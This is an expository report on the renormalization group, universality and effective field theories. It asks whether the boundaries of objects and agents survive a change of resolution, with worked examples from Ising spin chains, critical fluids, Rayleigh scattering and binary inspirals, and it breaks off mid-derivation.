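# Renormalization, effective theories and whether object and agent boundaries survive a change of resolution

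## What changes when a system is described more coarsely

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from theoretical physics for working out how the description of a system changes with scale. A physicist starts from a model with many small parts, replaces it with one that has fewer, larger parts, and compares the two. Repeating the step shows which features of the first model still matter at large scales. Physicists developed the method for quantum fields, and for magnets and fluids near a phase transition, where fluctuations of every size matter at once. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) describes it as a strategy for tackling such problems in steps, one for each length scale.

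The resolution, or scale, of a description is the smallest length or time it distinguishes. Unaided, people can distinguish fractions of a millimetre and fractions of a second, and most of the boundaries they draw around things suit that range. The question is whether a learner with a very different resolution would draw the same boundaries. A learner here is anything that builds a predictive model from observations, such as a person, an animal, a scientific community or a machine.

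Two learners could observe the same world as we do at very different resolutions. One records it in nanometres and nanoseconds. To this learner, a cell membrane is a band of jostling molecules a few units thick, and a person walking at a metre per second advances one unit of length per unit of time. The other learner's smallest units are the continent and the century, so few people or firms last as long as one unit of time. Would these learners find the boundaries we draw around a cell, a person and a firm?

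A learner with a fine-grained record of a system may not use the same boundaries we do, even though its record contains everything ours does. Someone could work out from that record where a membrane lies, but the learner's model may not use the membrane to make predictions. A learner with a coarser record still has some information about small-scale processes, just as a thermometer reading depends on the motion of molecules that the thermometer can't resolve. Physics can contribute a procedure for finding out what survives a change of resolution.

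### Adding random numbers

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, by averaging, summing out or grouping. The simplest example starts with a long list of independent random numbers from the same distribution. One step splits the list into groups of b and replaces each group with its sum divided by √b. The new list is b times shorter, and its numbers are again independent and share a distribution, so the step can be repeated. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) point out in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that this procedure has both essential ingredients of a renormalization group (RG) step, because it combines old variables into new ones and rescales the result.

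Cumulants are a convenient way to follow the distribution from step to step. They are a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean and the second the variance; the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of the bell curve (the normal or Gaussian distribution). For the bell curve itself, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. Adding independent numbers adds their cumulants, so a total of b numbers has b times the nth cumulant of one. Dividing the total by √b then divides its nth cumulant by b^(n/2). The two effects together give the rule for one step:

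new nth cumulant = b^(1−n/2) × old nth cumulant.

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, give the same rule for groups of two. Each doubling multiplies the mean by √2, leaves the variance unchanged, and shrinks the higher cumulants. After ten doublings, each entry on the list combines 1,024 of the original numbers. The mean has then grown 32-fold, the variance is unchanged, and the third and fourth cumulants have shrunk to 1/32 and 1/1024 of their original values.

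For example, one source produces exponential waiting times with an average of 1, such as the minutes until a Geiger counter's next click. These times are never negative and usually short, but occasionally very long. The other source is a fair coin toss, scored as 0 or 2.

| | Waiting time: one number | Waiting time: after ten doublings | Coin: one number | Coin: after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
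| Mean | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third cumulant | 2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth cumulant | 6 | 0.0059 | −2 | −0.0020 |

A single draw is often enough to tell the sources apart, since only one of them can produce 0.7. A learner that sees only the rescaled totals, each with a random reading error of about a tenth, would need several thousand totals to tell waiting times from coins. Without the reading error, the coin totals would be easy to spot because they all fall on a grid with steps of 1/16. Far fewer than ten doublings are enough to bring the distribution close to a bell curve. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) plots fair coins after four rounds of coarse-graining against a bell curve, and the two nearly coincide. With a biased coin, the curve is still close to a bell, but its centre has moved in the direction of the bias.

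### Flow, fixed points and relevance

A model's flow is the path its parameters take as coarse-graining is repeated. A fixed point is a model that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. In the example, any bell curve with mean zero is a fixed point, because the sum of two independent numbers drawn from it, divided by √2, has the same distribution as each number. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent numbers tend towards a bell curve. In terms of flow, every starting distribution with mean zero and finite variance moves towards the bell curve with the same variance.

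Parameters fall into three kinds according to what happens to them near a fixed point. The mean is relevant: if it starts slightly away from zero, each doubling takes it further away. All cumulants from the third onwards are irrelevant, because they shrink. The variance does neither, and physicists call such a parameter marginal. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, gets the same factors by another route. He distorts the bell curve slightly and works out how one step changes each independent kind of distortion. The kth kind changes by a factor of 2^(1−k/2), so every kind beyond the second dies away exponentially. (He subtracts the mean at the start, which is why his version has no growing mean.)

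Calling a distortion "irrelevant" means only that it shrinks with repeated doubling. The lopsidedness of the waiting times matters a great deal to anyone waiting for a single click, and some of it remains after any finite number of doublings. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) explains that the shrinking distortions set the rate at which the sums approach the bell curve and supply the corrections to it. The slowest of them to shrink therefore gives an estimate of the bell curve's remaining error.

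Universality means that systems that differ in microscopic detail behave the same way at large scales. The waiting times and the coin are a small example. Physicists use the word mostly for phase transitions. Wilson notes that fluids, magnets and alloys have the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how their properties change near the transition. He explains this by showing that they all flow to the same fixed point.

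These results depend on choices and conditions that the example makes look natural, including the divisor. Calvo and colleagues show that, for numbers with mean zero and finite variance, dividing each sum of two by anything larger than √2 makes the distribution collapse onto a single point, while dividing by anything smaller makes it spread without limit. An ordinary average divides the sum of b numbers by b, which multiplies the nth cumulant by b^(1−n), so the mean stays the same and the variance shrinks. With the same numbers and groups as before, the mean is now marginal and the variance irrelevant. Whether a variable is relevant therefore depends on the coarse-graining step and the fixed point, not on the variable alone.

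Finite variance is another condition. Without it, the sums can settle on one of a family of heavy-tailed distributions, the Lévy stable laws, each with its own divisor. For the Cauchy distribution, which is one of these, the divisor for a sum of two is 2, so each step takes an ordinary average. The average of 1,024 Cauchy numbers is exactly as spread out as a single one, so averaging does not give a steadier estimate.

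For objects, the most important condition is that the small-scale variables are independent. Correlations among them can persist from scale to scale and affect the large-scale result. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* acknowledges this limitation for its own models. In a model whose parts interact, the parameters to follow are the couplings, which set how strongly the variables affect one another.

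### What one variable tells about another

Two concepts from probability and information theory help measure exactly how much detail a coarser description loses. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning either one provides no further information about the other.

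The running example illustrates both. If the original numbers follow a bell curve, each one shares half a bit of information with the total of its pair but only about 0.0007 bits with the total of 1,024, so almost nothing about it is left at the top. The procedure can go one level at a time because the grand total is conditionally independent of the individual numbers, given the totals of the pairs. Anyone who needs only the grand total can therefore discard the individual numbers once the pairs are added up. Conditional independence also defines a Markov blanket, a proposed criterion for the boundary of an agent.

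### Where the method came from

The term "renormalization group" is older than its use here. According to Wilson, Ernst Stueckelberg and André Petermann first discussed such a group in a 1953 paper. They noticed that different ways of removing infinities from the quantum theory of electricity and light form a group of transformations. A year later Murray Gell-Mann and Francis Low, working independently, used this freedom to replace the electron's single electric charge with a family of values, one for each scale of momentum. These values range from the charge that laboratory instruments measure over centimetres to the "bare" charge in the equations.

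The step from there to grouping variables came from the study of magnets. Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, considered a grid of atomic magnets, each pointing up or down, close to the temperature at which the material loses its magnetism. He divided the grid into cells much larger than the spacing between atoms but much smaller than the correlation length, the distance over which the directions of the magnets remain statistically related. He then treated the total magnetization of each cell as a single variable, called a block spin, which also points up or down. Kadanoff assumed that he needed to include only interactions between neighbouring cells, so the coarse model was another magnet of the same type with a different effective temperature and field. Wegner (2016), in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*, credits this construction with explaining the scaling rules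 that Benjamin Widom had proposed and with laying the basis for Wilson's equations.

Wilson had been working towards something similar from quantum field theory, and recalled learning at Aspen in the summer of 1966 that Kadanoff had scooped him. His two papers of 1971 turned the picture into equations for the flow that a computer could iterate. To do this, he dropped the assumption, made by Kadanoff and by Gell-Mann and Low, that the coarse model has the same few couplings as the fine one. In Wilson's version, a step may produce any number of new couplings, but they have an order of importance, so a given accuracy needs only finitely many. He also warned that a fixed point is not guaranteed. For some transformations, repeated coarse-graining apparently produces interactions of longer and longer range and never settles.

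Strictly, "group" is the wrong word for this later method. Every operation in a mathematical group has an inverse, but nobody can recover 1,024 numbers from their total. A semigroup does not require inverses, and *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls the 1971 theory the "renormalization (semi-)group".

### Three things that can happen to a boundary

The list of random numbers contains no objects. Its entries are interchangeable, so any way of sorting them into groups of 1,024 gives totals with the same distribution. A learner can find a boundary around a cell or a firm only if the parts depend on one another in a way that favours some groupings over others. In a magnet, the natural choice is to combine variables that are neighbours on the grid. DeDeo (2014), in *State-Space Compression, Coarse-Graining, and the Averaging of Life and Mind*, calls renormalization "a principled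 coarse-graining of space-time" and observes that biological and cultural systems may have no natural spatial arrangement to guide the grouping. A firm with staff in six cities and its accounts in a seventh is one such system, so choosing what to group is a large part of the problem.

When a learner changes resolution, one of three things may happen to a boundary. These are working distinctions for this report, not terms from the physics literature, and later sections rely on them.

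1. **The learner finds it in the same place.** "Same" here means to within the coarser of the two resolutions. A light microscope cannot show a cell membrane as a layer with two sides, but the outline it gives of the cell agrees with an electron microscope's to within a few hundred nanometres.

2. **It is reduced to a few numbers about the whole object.** Bathroom scales give a person's weight and no information about where the skin runs. A stock index includes a firm as a price and a number of shares. The shape of the edge has gone, though the object still has variables of its own.

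3. **It is not represented.** In a table of population by continent and century, each person adds one to some entry and no variable belongs to any of them. Exchange one person for another on the same continent and the table is the same.

The second and third outcomes differ in whether the learner's model has a variable specific to that object. A whole can have such a variable even when its parts do not. For example, after ten doublings, the model has a total for each group of 1,024 random numbers but no variable for any individual number.

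The third outcome can also occur for learners with fine resolution. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so no influence can cross a person from head to foot in that time, let alone a firm. A learner who predicts only the next nanosecond needs just each molecule's near surroundings and has no use for the person or the firm as objects. To predict a second ahead, which is a billion such steps, it helps a good deal to know that the molecules belong to somebody who is about to stand up. The outcome therefore depends on how far ahead the learner has to predict as well as on resolution, which fixes only the smallest interval the learner distinguishes.

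## Coarse-graining an interacting system and sorting its parameters

When the variables of a system affect one another, a coarse-graining step involves both adding them up in groups and working out how strongly the groups affect one another. Physicists usually practise on the Ising model, the grid of atomic magnets that Kadanoff used, in which each magnet is a spin with the value +1 (up) or −1 (down). A coupling K sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of each arrangement of spins is proportional to its weight, which is the product of one factor for each pair of neighbours, e^K if the two agree and e^(−K) if they disagree. K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so heating the magnet lowers K.

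### The steps in order

1. Choose the variables that describe the system, such as the spins.
2. Choose a rule that replaces them with fewer variables. It may keep every second spin, or give each block of spins a single new spin that follows the majority. The new spacing is b times the old one.
3. Sum out the detail: for each arrangement of the new variables, add up the weights of all the detailed arrangements that fit it.
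4. Rescale, by measuring every length in units of the new spacing.
5. Read off the new couplings K′, which are the ones that would produce the summed weights.
6. Repeat the step on the new model.
7. Find the fixed points, K*.
8. Linearise: start slightly away from a fixed point and work out, to first order, how one step changes the deviation.
9. Write the factor by which a deviation changes as b^y, and sort the parameters by the exponent y, which is positive for relevant parameters, negative for irrelevant ones and zero for marginal ones.

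In this procedure, we average neighbouring points and work out the couplings between the averages. Delamotte (2008), in *An introduction to the nonperturbative renormalization group*, warns that the common comparison to lowering a microscope's magnification leaves out the second step, which is the most important. A learner with a coarser resolution therefore needs new laws as well as new variables.

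### A chain of spins, worked exactly

The simplest interacting case is a single row of spins. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, keep every second spin and sum over the rest. Each summed spin sits between two kept ones. If these neighbours agree, the middle spin matches either both, with weight e^(2K), or neither, with weight e^(−2K). If they disagree, the middle spin matches exactly one of them whichever way it points, so both orientations have weight 1.

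With K = 1, the totals are 7.52 when the neighbours agree and 2 when they disagree, a ratio of 3.76. A direct coupling K′ between the two neighbours would give a ratio of e^(2K′), so K′ is half the natural logarithm of 3.76, or 0.66. The general rule is

e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

*Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) derives the second form by writing each factor as cosh K × (1 + ss′ tanh K), where s and s′ are the two spins. Multiplying two such factors and summing over the shared spin s′ cancels every term that contains s′ once. The result is proportional to 1 + ss″ tanh² K, where s and s″ are the outer spins.

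In a long chain, tanh K is also the correlation between neighbours, meaning the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. Spins two places apart have correlation tanh² K, and a coarse-graining step turns them into neighbours. The correlation falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the correlation length.

| Steps taken | Coupling K | Correlation of neighbours | Neighbours that disagree | Correlation length, in current spacings |
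|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 12% | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 21% | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 33% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% | 0.46 |

The correlation length halves at each step only because the unit of length doubles. In the original spacings it is 3.67 throughout.

*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a course in quantum mechanics, explains that the method depends on the partial sum being itself an Ising model with a different coupling, as it is for the chain. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the step is exact here and adds no new kinds of interaction, whereas on most lattices summing out spins also creates couplings between more distant ones. A learner that keeps every eighth spin of the chain can therefore describe those spins exactly with a single coupling of 0.11.

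The closest thing to an object in this chain is a run of spins that point the same way, with a boundary wherever the direction switches. Runs in the original chain average 8.4 spins, compared with 2 for fair coin tosses. For the learner that keeps every eighth spin, runs average only 2.3 kept spins, so they are of almost no use to it even though its model is exact.

The chain has two fixed points. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at infinite K, which means zero temperature, they all agree. Every finite K flows to zero, so Singh and Singh conclude that the chain has no phase transition. Near zero temperature, the useful measure of deviation is the chance that two neighbours disagree. It roughly doubles with each step, because each new link spans two old ones and a switch in either makes the new neighbours disagree. With b = 2, this gives y = 1, so temperature is relevant at that fixed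 point. (Singh and Singh find a factor of 1 because they follow K itself, which falls by only about 0.35 per step when it is large.)

### A lattice that needs an approximation

A triangular lattice of spins has a phase transition, but summing out its detail creates infinitely many kinds of coupling. In the 1970s, Niemeijer and van Leeuwen developed a way to calculate the flow approximately while keeping only a few kinds of coupling. They divided the lattice into triangles of three spins and gave each triangle a block spin that follows the majority. The block spins form another triangular lattice with √3 times the original spacing.

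The simplest version keeps only the coupling between neighbouring blocks and treats the links between blocks as weak. Four arrangements of a triangle have an upward majority. One has all three spins up, with weight e^(3K), and the other three each have one spin pointing down, with weight e^(−K). The average value of any one spin in such a triangle is therefore

m = (e^(3K) + e^(−K)) / (e^(3K) + 3e^(−K)).

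Two links join each pair of neighbouring blocks. To first order, each link contributes K × m × m to the new coupling, so K′ = 2Km². (Delamotte's printed formula omits the square, but the fixed point he gives requires it.)

A fixed point requires m² = 1/2, which gives K* = 0.336. Repeated steps from K = 0.30 give 0.28, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.17, moving towards independent spins, while steps from K = 0.40 give 0.45, 0.54, 0.75 and 1.24, moving towards complete agreement. Close to the fixed point, each step multiplies a deviation by about 1.62. Since b is √3, y is ln 1.62 / ln √3, or about 0.88.

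This lattice also has an exact solution, so the errors are known.

| | First-order scheme | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling at the transition | 0.336 | 0.275 |
| y for temperature | 0.88 | 1 |
| y for magnetic field | 1.37 | 1.875 |
| δ | 2.17 | 15 |

When a magnet at its transition temperature is placed in a weak magnetic field, its magnetization grows as the field to the power 1/δ. In two dimensions, the exponent δ equals the field's y divided by 2 − y, so a moderate error in y causes a very large error in δ.

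The scheme correctly finds an unstable fixed point between order and disorder, and correctly classes both temperature and field as relevant. However, it wrongly predicts that a magnet with K = 0.30 flows towards disorder, whereas the magnet is ordered in the exact solution. A rough calculation can therefore identify the parameters that matter and still misplace the boundary between two kinds of large-scale behaviour.

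The majority rule is probably not the cause. *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps* (2024) applied it to simulated Ising lattices, without approximating the sum, and recovered the correct exponent for the magnetization. However, *Majority Rule at Low Temperatures on the Square and Triangular Lattices* reports that van Enter, Fernández and Sokal proved a limit to the rule at low temperature, where for some block sizes the block spins no longer follow any model with well-behaved couplings.

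Delamotte reports that keeping more couplings quickly improves the triangular scheme, but larger calculations don't improve every method. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) compares two families of approximation. The older family gives reasonably accurate exponents in its simplest form, but more elaborate versions seem unlikely to reduce the error steadily to zero. The newer family is less accurate at first, and its error apparently shrinks slowly as the calculation grows. In the paper's own results, however, the temperature exponents hardly improved, and the magnetic exponents did not match the known values well.

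The sums are approximate, which is also why coarse-graining takes many small steps. If they were exact, one large block would work as well as a series of small ones. Delamotte illustrates this with a quantity that decays exponentially at a rate of 10% an hour. The approximation is to subtract 10% of the starting amount for each hour that passes. Doing this in a single step for 20 hours gives minus 100% of the starting amount, which is absurd. Repeating the calculation every hour with the amount that remains gives 12%, close to the correct 13.5%.

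### Sorting the parameters

Most models have several couplings, and each new one may depend on all the old ones. Efrati and colleagues use a response matrix to describe how much each new coupling changes when an old one changes slightly. Certain combinations of couplings (the eigenvectors of the matrix) grow or shrink by a fixed factor, and each of these combinations has its own exponent y.

Singh and Singh's chain with two alternating couplings, K₁ and K₂, is a case that anyone can work by hand. Replacing three links with one preserves the alternation:

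tanh K₁′ = (tanh K₁)² tanh K₂ and tanh K₂′ = (tanh K₂)² tanh K₁.

Let a₁ and a₂ stand for −ln tanh K₁ and −ln tanh K₂. The rules then become a₁′ = 2a₁ + a₂ and a₂′ = a₁ + 2a₂. Each step triples the sum a₁ + a₂ and leaves the difference a₁ − a₂ unchanged. Since b = 3, the sum has y = 1 and is relevant, while the difference has y = 0 and is marginal. The sum equals 2 divided by the correlation length.

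If the couplings start at 2.00 and 1.00, they become 0.88 and 0.63 after one step and 0.29 and 0.23 after two. Because the sum keeps growing and the difference does not, the chain looks more and more uniform, and the correlation length alone nearly describes it. The grouping rule also matters, because summing out every second spin makes the chain uniform at once, and a learner that coarse-grained this way would never find the alternation.

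The exponents determine how quickly the parameters separate. The table shows how four small deviations from a fixed point change when b = 2, so ten steps increase the length scale by a factor of about 1,000.

| Exponent y | At the start | After five steps | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (relevant) | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 0 (marginal) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.83 (irrelevant) | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.0016 |
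| −2 (irrelevant) | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The relevant deviation starts 500 times smaller than the irrelevant ones and ends at about 1, where the first-order calculation stops being reliable. The irrelevant deviation with y = −2 has by then shrunk to less than a millionth. The slowest-shrinking deviation in a three-dimensional Ising magnet has y = −0.83, and its effects are still detectable after ten doublings. Whether a marginal parameter slowly grows or shrinks depends on higher-order terms, so the first-order calculation cannot determine it.

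A relevant deviation grows only in the model's rescaled units, because discarding detail cannot add information. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) measure the difference between two parameter settings of a model by how easily they can be distinguished using data. On this measure, coarse-graining preserves differences in relevant parameters and compresses differences in irrelevant ones. Coarse data are therefore still enough to measure the relevant parameters well, but settings that differ only in irrelevant parameters become increasingly hard to distinguish.

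### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

Carbon dioxide has a critical point at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Just below that temperature, the difference between the liquid and gas densities is proportional to (Tc − T)^β, where Tc is the critical temperature. The magnetization of a magnet follows the same kind of law near the temperature at which it vanishes. Holovatch (2018), in *Introduction to renormalization*, recounts that Pierre Curie noticed the likeness between iron and carbon dioxide in 1895. Some magnets whose spins point only up or down along one axis, such as iron fluoride and manganese fluoride, also have the same exponents as xenon, sulphur hexafluoride and carbon dioxide.

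Wilson attributed such matches to a shared fixed point. Realistic models of xenon and manganese fluoride each have a vast number of parameters, and the two sets differ. Most of these parameters are irrelevant and shrink within a few steps. Bringing either system close to its critical point makes the relevant deviations very small, so they take many steps to grow. Meanwhile, both models approach the same fixed point and lose nearly all their initial differences. They then move away from it at rates that depend only on the fixed point's exponents.

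The exponent of the correlation length follows from this picture. Let t be the fractional distance from the critical temperature and y the temperature exponent. After n steps, this distance has grown to t × b^(ny). When it reaches about 1, the system is no longer near its critical point, and the correlation length is about one current spacing, or b^n = t^(−1/y) original spacings. For a three-dimensional Ising magnet, y is about 1.59, so at 0.1% above the critical temperature the correlation length is roughly 80 original spacings, times a constant that depends on the material.

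Temperature and magnetic field are the only relevant parameters here, and their exponents determine all the other critical exponents. With y at 1.59 for temperature and 2.48 for the field, β is (3 − 2.48)/1.59, or about 0.33. An experimenter also has to adjust two quantities to reach the critical point, temperature and field for a magnet or temperature and pressure for a fluid.

Measurements on fluids test the explanation. The table compares results collected in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* with the theoretical values that Holovatch gives. Near the critical point, the specific heat varies as |T − Tc|^(−α).

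| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: spins along one axis (Ising) | 0.109 | 0.326 |
| Theory: spins free to turn in a plane | −0.011 | 0.347 |
| Theory: spins free to turn in any direction | −0.122 | 0.366 |
| Measured: liquid–vapour transitions | 0.1075 ± 0.0054; 0.1084 ± 0.0023; 0.111 ± 0.001 | 0.324 ± 0.002; 0.341 ± 0.002 |

The two measurements of β differ by several times their stated errors, and the higher one is closer to the value for spins in a plane. The specific heat settles the question, because all three measurements of α are near 0.11, far from the negative values in the other rows. *Improved high-temperature expansion* also reports that fluid mixtures and one-axis magnets broadly agree with these results, with small discrepancies. Some discrepancies are expected because the irrelevant parameters still have some effect at any finite distance from the critical point. *Critical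 Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* adds that fluids have corrections that magnets lack, because a magnet is exactly symmetric under swapping up and down, while a fluid is only approximately symmetric under swapping high and low density.

The fixed point a system approaches depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of its variables and the range of its interactions. The critical temperature varies from substance to substance, so it is not universal.

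The visible edges in a snapshot of a magnet's spins can be misleading about the large-scale physics. In a three-dimensional magnet, the patches of aligned spins that point against the overall magnetization join up across the whole sample below the critical temperature, and no thermodynamic quantity changes abruptly when they do. Delamotte says it is therefore wrong to picture the correlation length, as many people do, as the typical size of the patches, with patches of every size at the critical temperature. Fortuin–Kasteleyn clusters do become critical at that temperature. Physicists construct them from the visible patches by randomly cutting some of the links between aligned neighbours, with a probability that depends on the temperature, so the clusters' edges often run between spins that point the same way.

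### Relevance depends on the fixed point

Suppose a chemist dilutes a magnet by replacing a few of its atoms at random with non-magnetic ones, for instance by mixing zinc into iron fluoride. Holovatch explains Harris's rule that weak dilution leaves the exponents unchanged if α is negative in the pure magnet. If the spins point along one axis, α is positive, so dilution is relevant and the magnet moves to a different fixed point with different exponents. If the spins can turn in any direction, α is negative and the effect of dilution disappears under coarse-graining.

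Both changes are slow. The exponent y for weak dilution is α times the temperature exponent, which gives about +0.17 for the one-axis magnet and −0.17 for the other. After the scale doubles ten times, the effect of dilution has slightly more than tripled in the one-axis magnet and shrunk to about 30% of its original size in the other.

Different fixed points can also govern a system's behavior at different scales, which physicists call crossover. Some ionic fluids, which consist of charged particles, seemed for years to follow mean-field theory, in which each particle responds only to the average effect of the others and β = 1/2. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, the general consensus is now that all ionic fluids have Ising exponents, though sometimes only extremely close to the critical point. At the mean-field fixed point, the coupling between fluctuations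 is zero. In three dimensions a small coupling has y = 1, so one that starts at 0.01 needs about seven doublings of the length scale to matter. An experimenter who stays far enough from the critical point to keep the correlation length under about 100 spacings would measure mean-field exponents and see no sign of the coming change.

In the chain of spins, crossover changes what a learner can use. With K = 5, neighbours disagree only about once in 22,000 links, and the correlation length is about 11,000 spacings. A learner that records 100 neighbouring spins at a time finds them all pointing the same way in 99.5% of its records, so one variable, the shared direction, is nearly always enough. This learner sees the chain close to the zero-temperature fixed point. A second learner, which keeps one spin in every 100,000, sees it close to the fixed point of independent spins, and its record is,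 to any practical accuracy, a series of fair coin tosses. Neither learner has much use for the places where the direction switches, but a learner that keeps one spin in 1,000 does. Its runs of aligned spins are about 23 spins long on average, so the direction of the current run is a good guide to the next spin.

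## Describing an object from far away and estimating the error

A model that leaves out the irrelevant parameters is always slightly wrong. An effective theory uses only the variables needed at one range of scales and includes a way to estimate that error. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) gives the example of engineers, who design bridges using the measured stiffness of steel and don't need to know about the forces inside its nuclei. The method relies on scale separation, a wide gap between the scale of the omitted detail and the scale being described.

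### Writing an effective theory

1. List the variables visible at the chosen scale.
2. Write down every term that can be built from them without breaking the symmetries of the problem.
3. Order the terms by powers of a small ratio δ, usually the size of the object divided by the wavelength or distance of observation. Physicists call this power counting.
4. Fix the coefficient of each term, either by measurement or by matching. Matching means calculating the same quantity in a finer theory and choosing the coefficients that make the two answers agree.
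5. Keep the terms up to δⁿ. The first term dropped, of order δⁿ⁺¹, gives an estimate of the error.

For example, the electric potential of a cluster of charges of size a, measured at a large distance r, is a sum of terms called multipoles. The l = 0 term depends only on the total charge, and term l is smaller by a factor of about (a/r)^l. At a distance of 100a, each term is about a hundred times smaller than the one before, so an observer who measures the potential to one part in a million can determine the terms up to l = 3, which contain 16 coefficients. All other details of how the charges are arranged change the potential by less than the measurement error.

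The estimate assumes that the coefficients are all of order one once the powers of a are factored out. It still holds if symmetry makes some of them zero, but it can fail if one is unexpectedly large, because a higher-order term could then exceed a lower-order one.

Some good approximations can't be improved step by step, because they aren't the first term of a series. Manohar's example is a simple quark model that predicts the properties of particles such as the proton to within about 25%.

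An effective theory need not come from thinning out the variables of a finer one. In 1966, physicists calculated how pions scatter off one another before anyone had written down the theory of the quarks inside them. Manohar therefore rejects the older view that all effective theories are derived this way, and advises choosing variables to suit the problem. The choice isn't always unique. He cites Sidney Coleman's proof that two theories of particles on a line, the sine-Gordon and Thirring models, make identical predictions. The basic particle of the sine-Gordon model is a bound pair in the Thirring model. Two learners, each using one of these theories, could predict equally well and disagree about which objects are made of which.

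### Why an atom scatters blue light more than red

Green light has a wavelength of about 500 nm and an atom is about 0.1 nm across, so the light's electric and magnetic fields, E and B, are almost uniform across the atom. The variables of the effective theory are the atom's position and the values of E and B at that position.

Symmetry removes most of the possible terms. A spherical atom has no preferred direction, so the energy can't contain E or B alone. The simplest remaining combinations are E², B² and E·B, and mirror symmetry rules out E·B because it changes sign in a mirror. Because the atom is neutral, the energy can depend only on the fields, not on the potentials used to calculate them, since many different potentials describe the same fields. This rule is called gauge invariance.

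The square of a field is an energy per unit volume, so each coefficient must have units of volume. Holstein's *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* uses the atom's volume as the natural estimate. Kaplan's *Five lectures on effective field theory* (2005) notes that the magnetic coefficient is much smaller in small atoms, which only the finer theory explains. This leaves one important number, the polarizability, which measures how far a given electric field pulls the atom's positive and negative charge apart. For hydrogen it is 0.00067 nm³, compared with a volume of 0.00052 nm³ for a sphere 0.1 nm across.

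Counting dimensions now gives the dependence on wavelength:

1. The scattered field at distance R equals the incoming field times some length f, divided by R.
2. The charge separation is proportional to the polarizability, so f is too. The polarizability is a volume.
3. The only other length available is the wavelength λ. To turn a volume into a length, f must be proportional to volume/λ².
4. The scattered power is proportional to f², and therefore to volume²/λ⁴.

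This is Rayleigh's law. Light of 450 nm scatters (700/450)⁴ ≈ 5.9 times as strongly as light of 700 nm, which is the main reason the sky is blue. The argument gives the power of λ but not the constant in front. That constant is about 13,000 in the full formula, mostly because the natural measure of length for a wave is λ/2π.

The symmetry step is essential. If the atom had a net charge, a term in the potentials would be possible, and a free electron does in fact scatter all visible colours equally. Manohar estimates how often two photons scatter off each other, and shows what happens if the calculation ignores gauge invariance. For photons of 1 eV, the two answers differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. (He prints 10⁴⁸, but his formula gives the smaller number.)

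### The size of the corrections

The ratio of the atom's size to the wavelength is 0.1/500, or 1/5000. Corrections due to the variation of the field across the atom should scale as the square of this ratio, or one part in 25 million. Using λ/2π instead of the wavelength makes them one or two parts in a million. If size were the atom's only scale, Rayleigh's law would be nearly exact.

However, the atom also has an excitation energy, the least energy that moves an electron into a higher state. Kaplan argues that the theory breaks down as the photon's energy approaches this value, long before the wavelength shrinks to the size of the atom. A photon of 500 nm light carries 2.5 eV, about a quarter of hydrogen's excitation energy of 10.2 eV.

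Kaplan puts the first correction at the order of this ratio, and Holstein puts it at the order of the ratio squared. Holstein's estimate is correct for an atom that takes no energy from the light, because the first-power term is proportional to the difference between the photon's energy before and after scattering, which is zero. This makes the correction to f about 6%. Treating hydrogen as a single oscillator with an energy of 10.2 eV increases the scattering of 500 nm light by about 13% and raises the ratio of blue to red scattering from 5.9 to about 6.4.

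The atom is therefore far smaller than the light's wavelength, but its time scale is only about four times shorter than the light's. An oscillation at hydrogen's lowest excitation energy takes 0.4 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), while one cycle of the light takes 1.7. So an object can be far too small for a learner with a fixed resolution to see its shape, yet respond too slowly for a single number to describe it.

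### Stars and black holes as points

Two dense stars or black holes that orbit each other lose energy to gravitational waves and spiral inwards. Their orbital speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, rises from about 0.1 to 0.4 while a detector such as LIGO can follow the inspiral. Physicists calculate the motion as a series in v², in which the v² term is the first post-Newtonian order, the v⁴ term is the second, and so on. A pair of neutron stars completes roughly 10,000 cycles while the detector can follow it, so a small error in the orbit adds up to a noticeable error in the timing of the waves.

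Treating the bodies as points led to infinities in the calculations at order v⁶. Goldberger and Rothstein (2005) dealt with these infinities in *An Effective Field Theory of Gravity for Extended Objects* by writing an effective theory. Its leading term for each body contains only the mass. The further terms combine the curvature of spacetime at the body's position in every way that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The terms with a single factor of curvature absorb the infinities at order v⁶. These terms have no measurable effect, because redefining the variables that describe spacetime removes them.

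The size of a non-spinning body first matters in terms with two factors of curvature, which describe how tides deform it. The order follows from a short calculation for two bodies of mass m and radius r_s at separation r, with G as Newton's constant:

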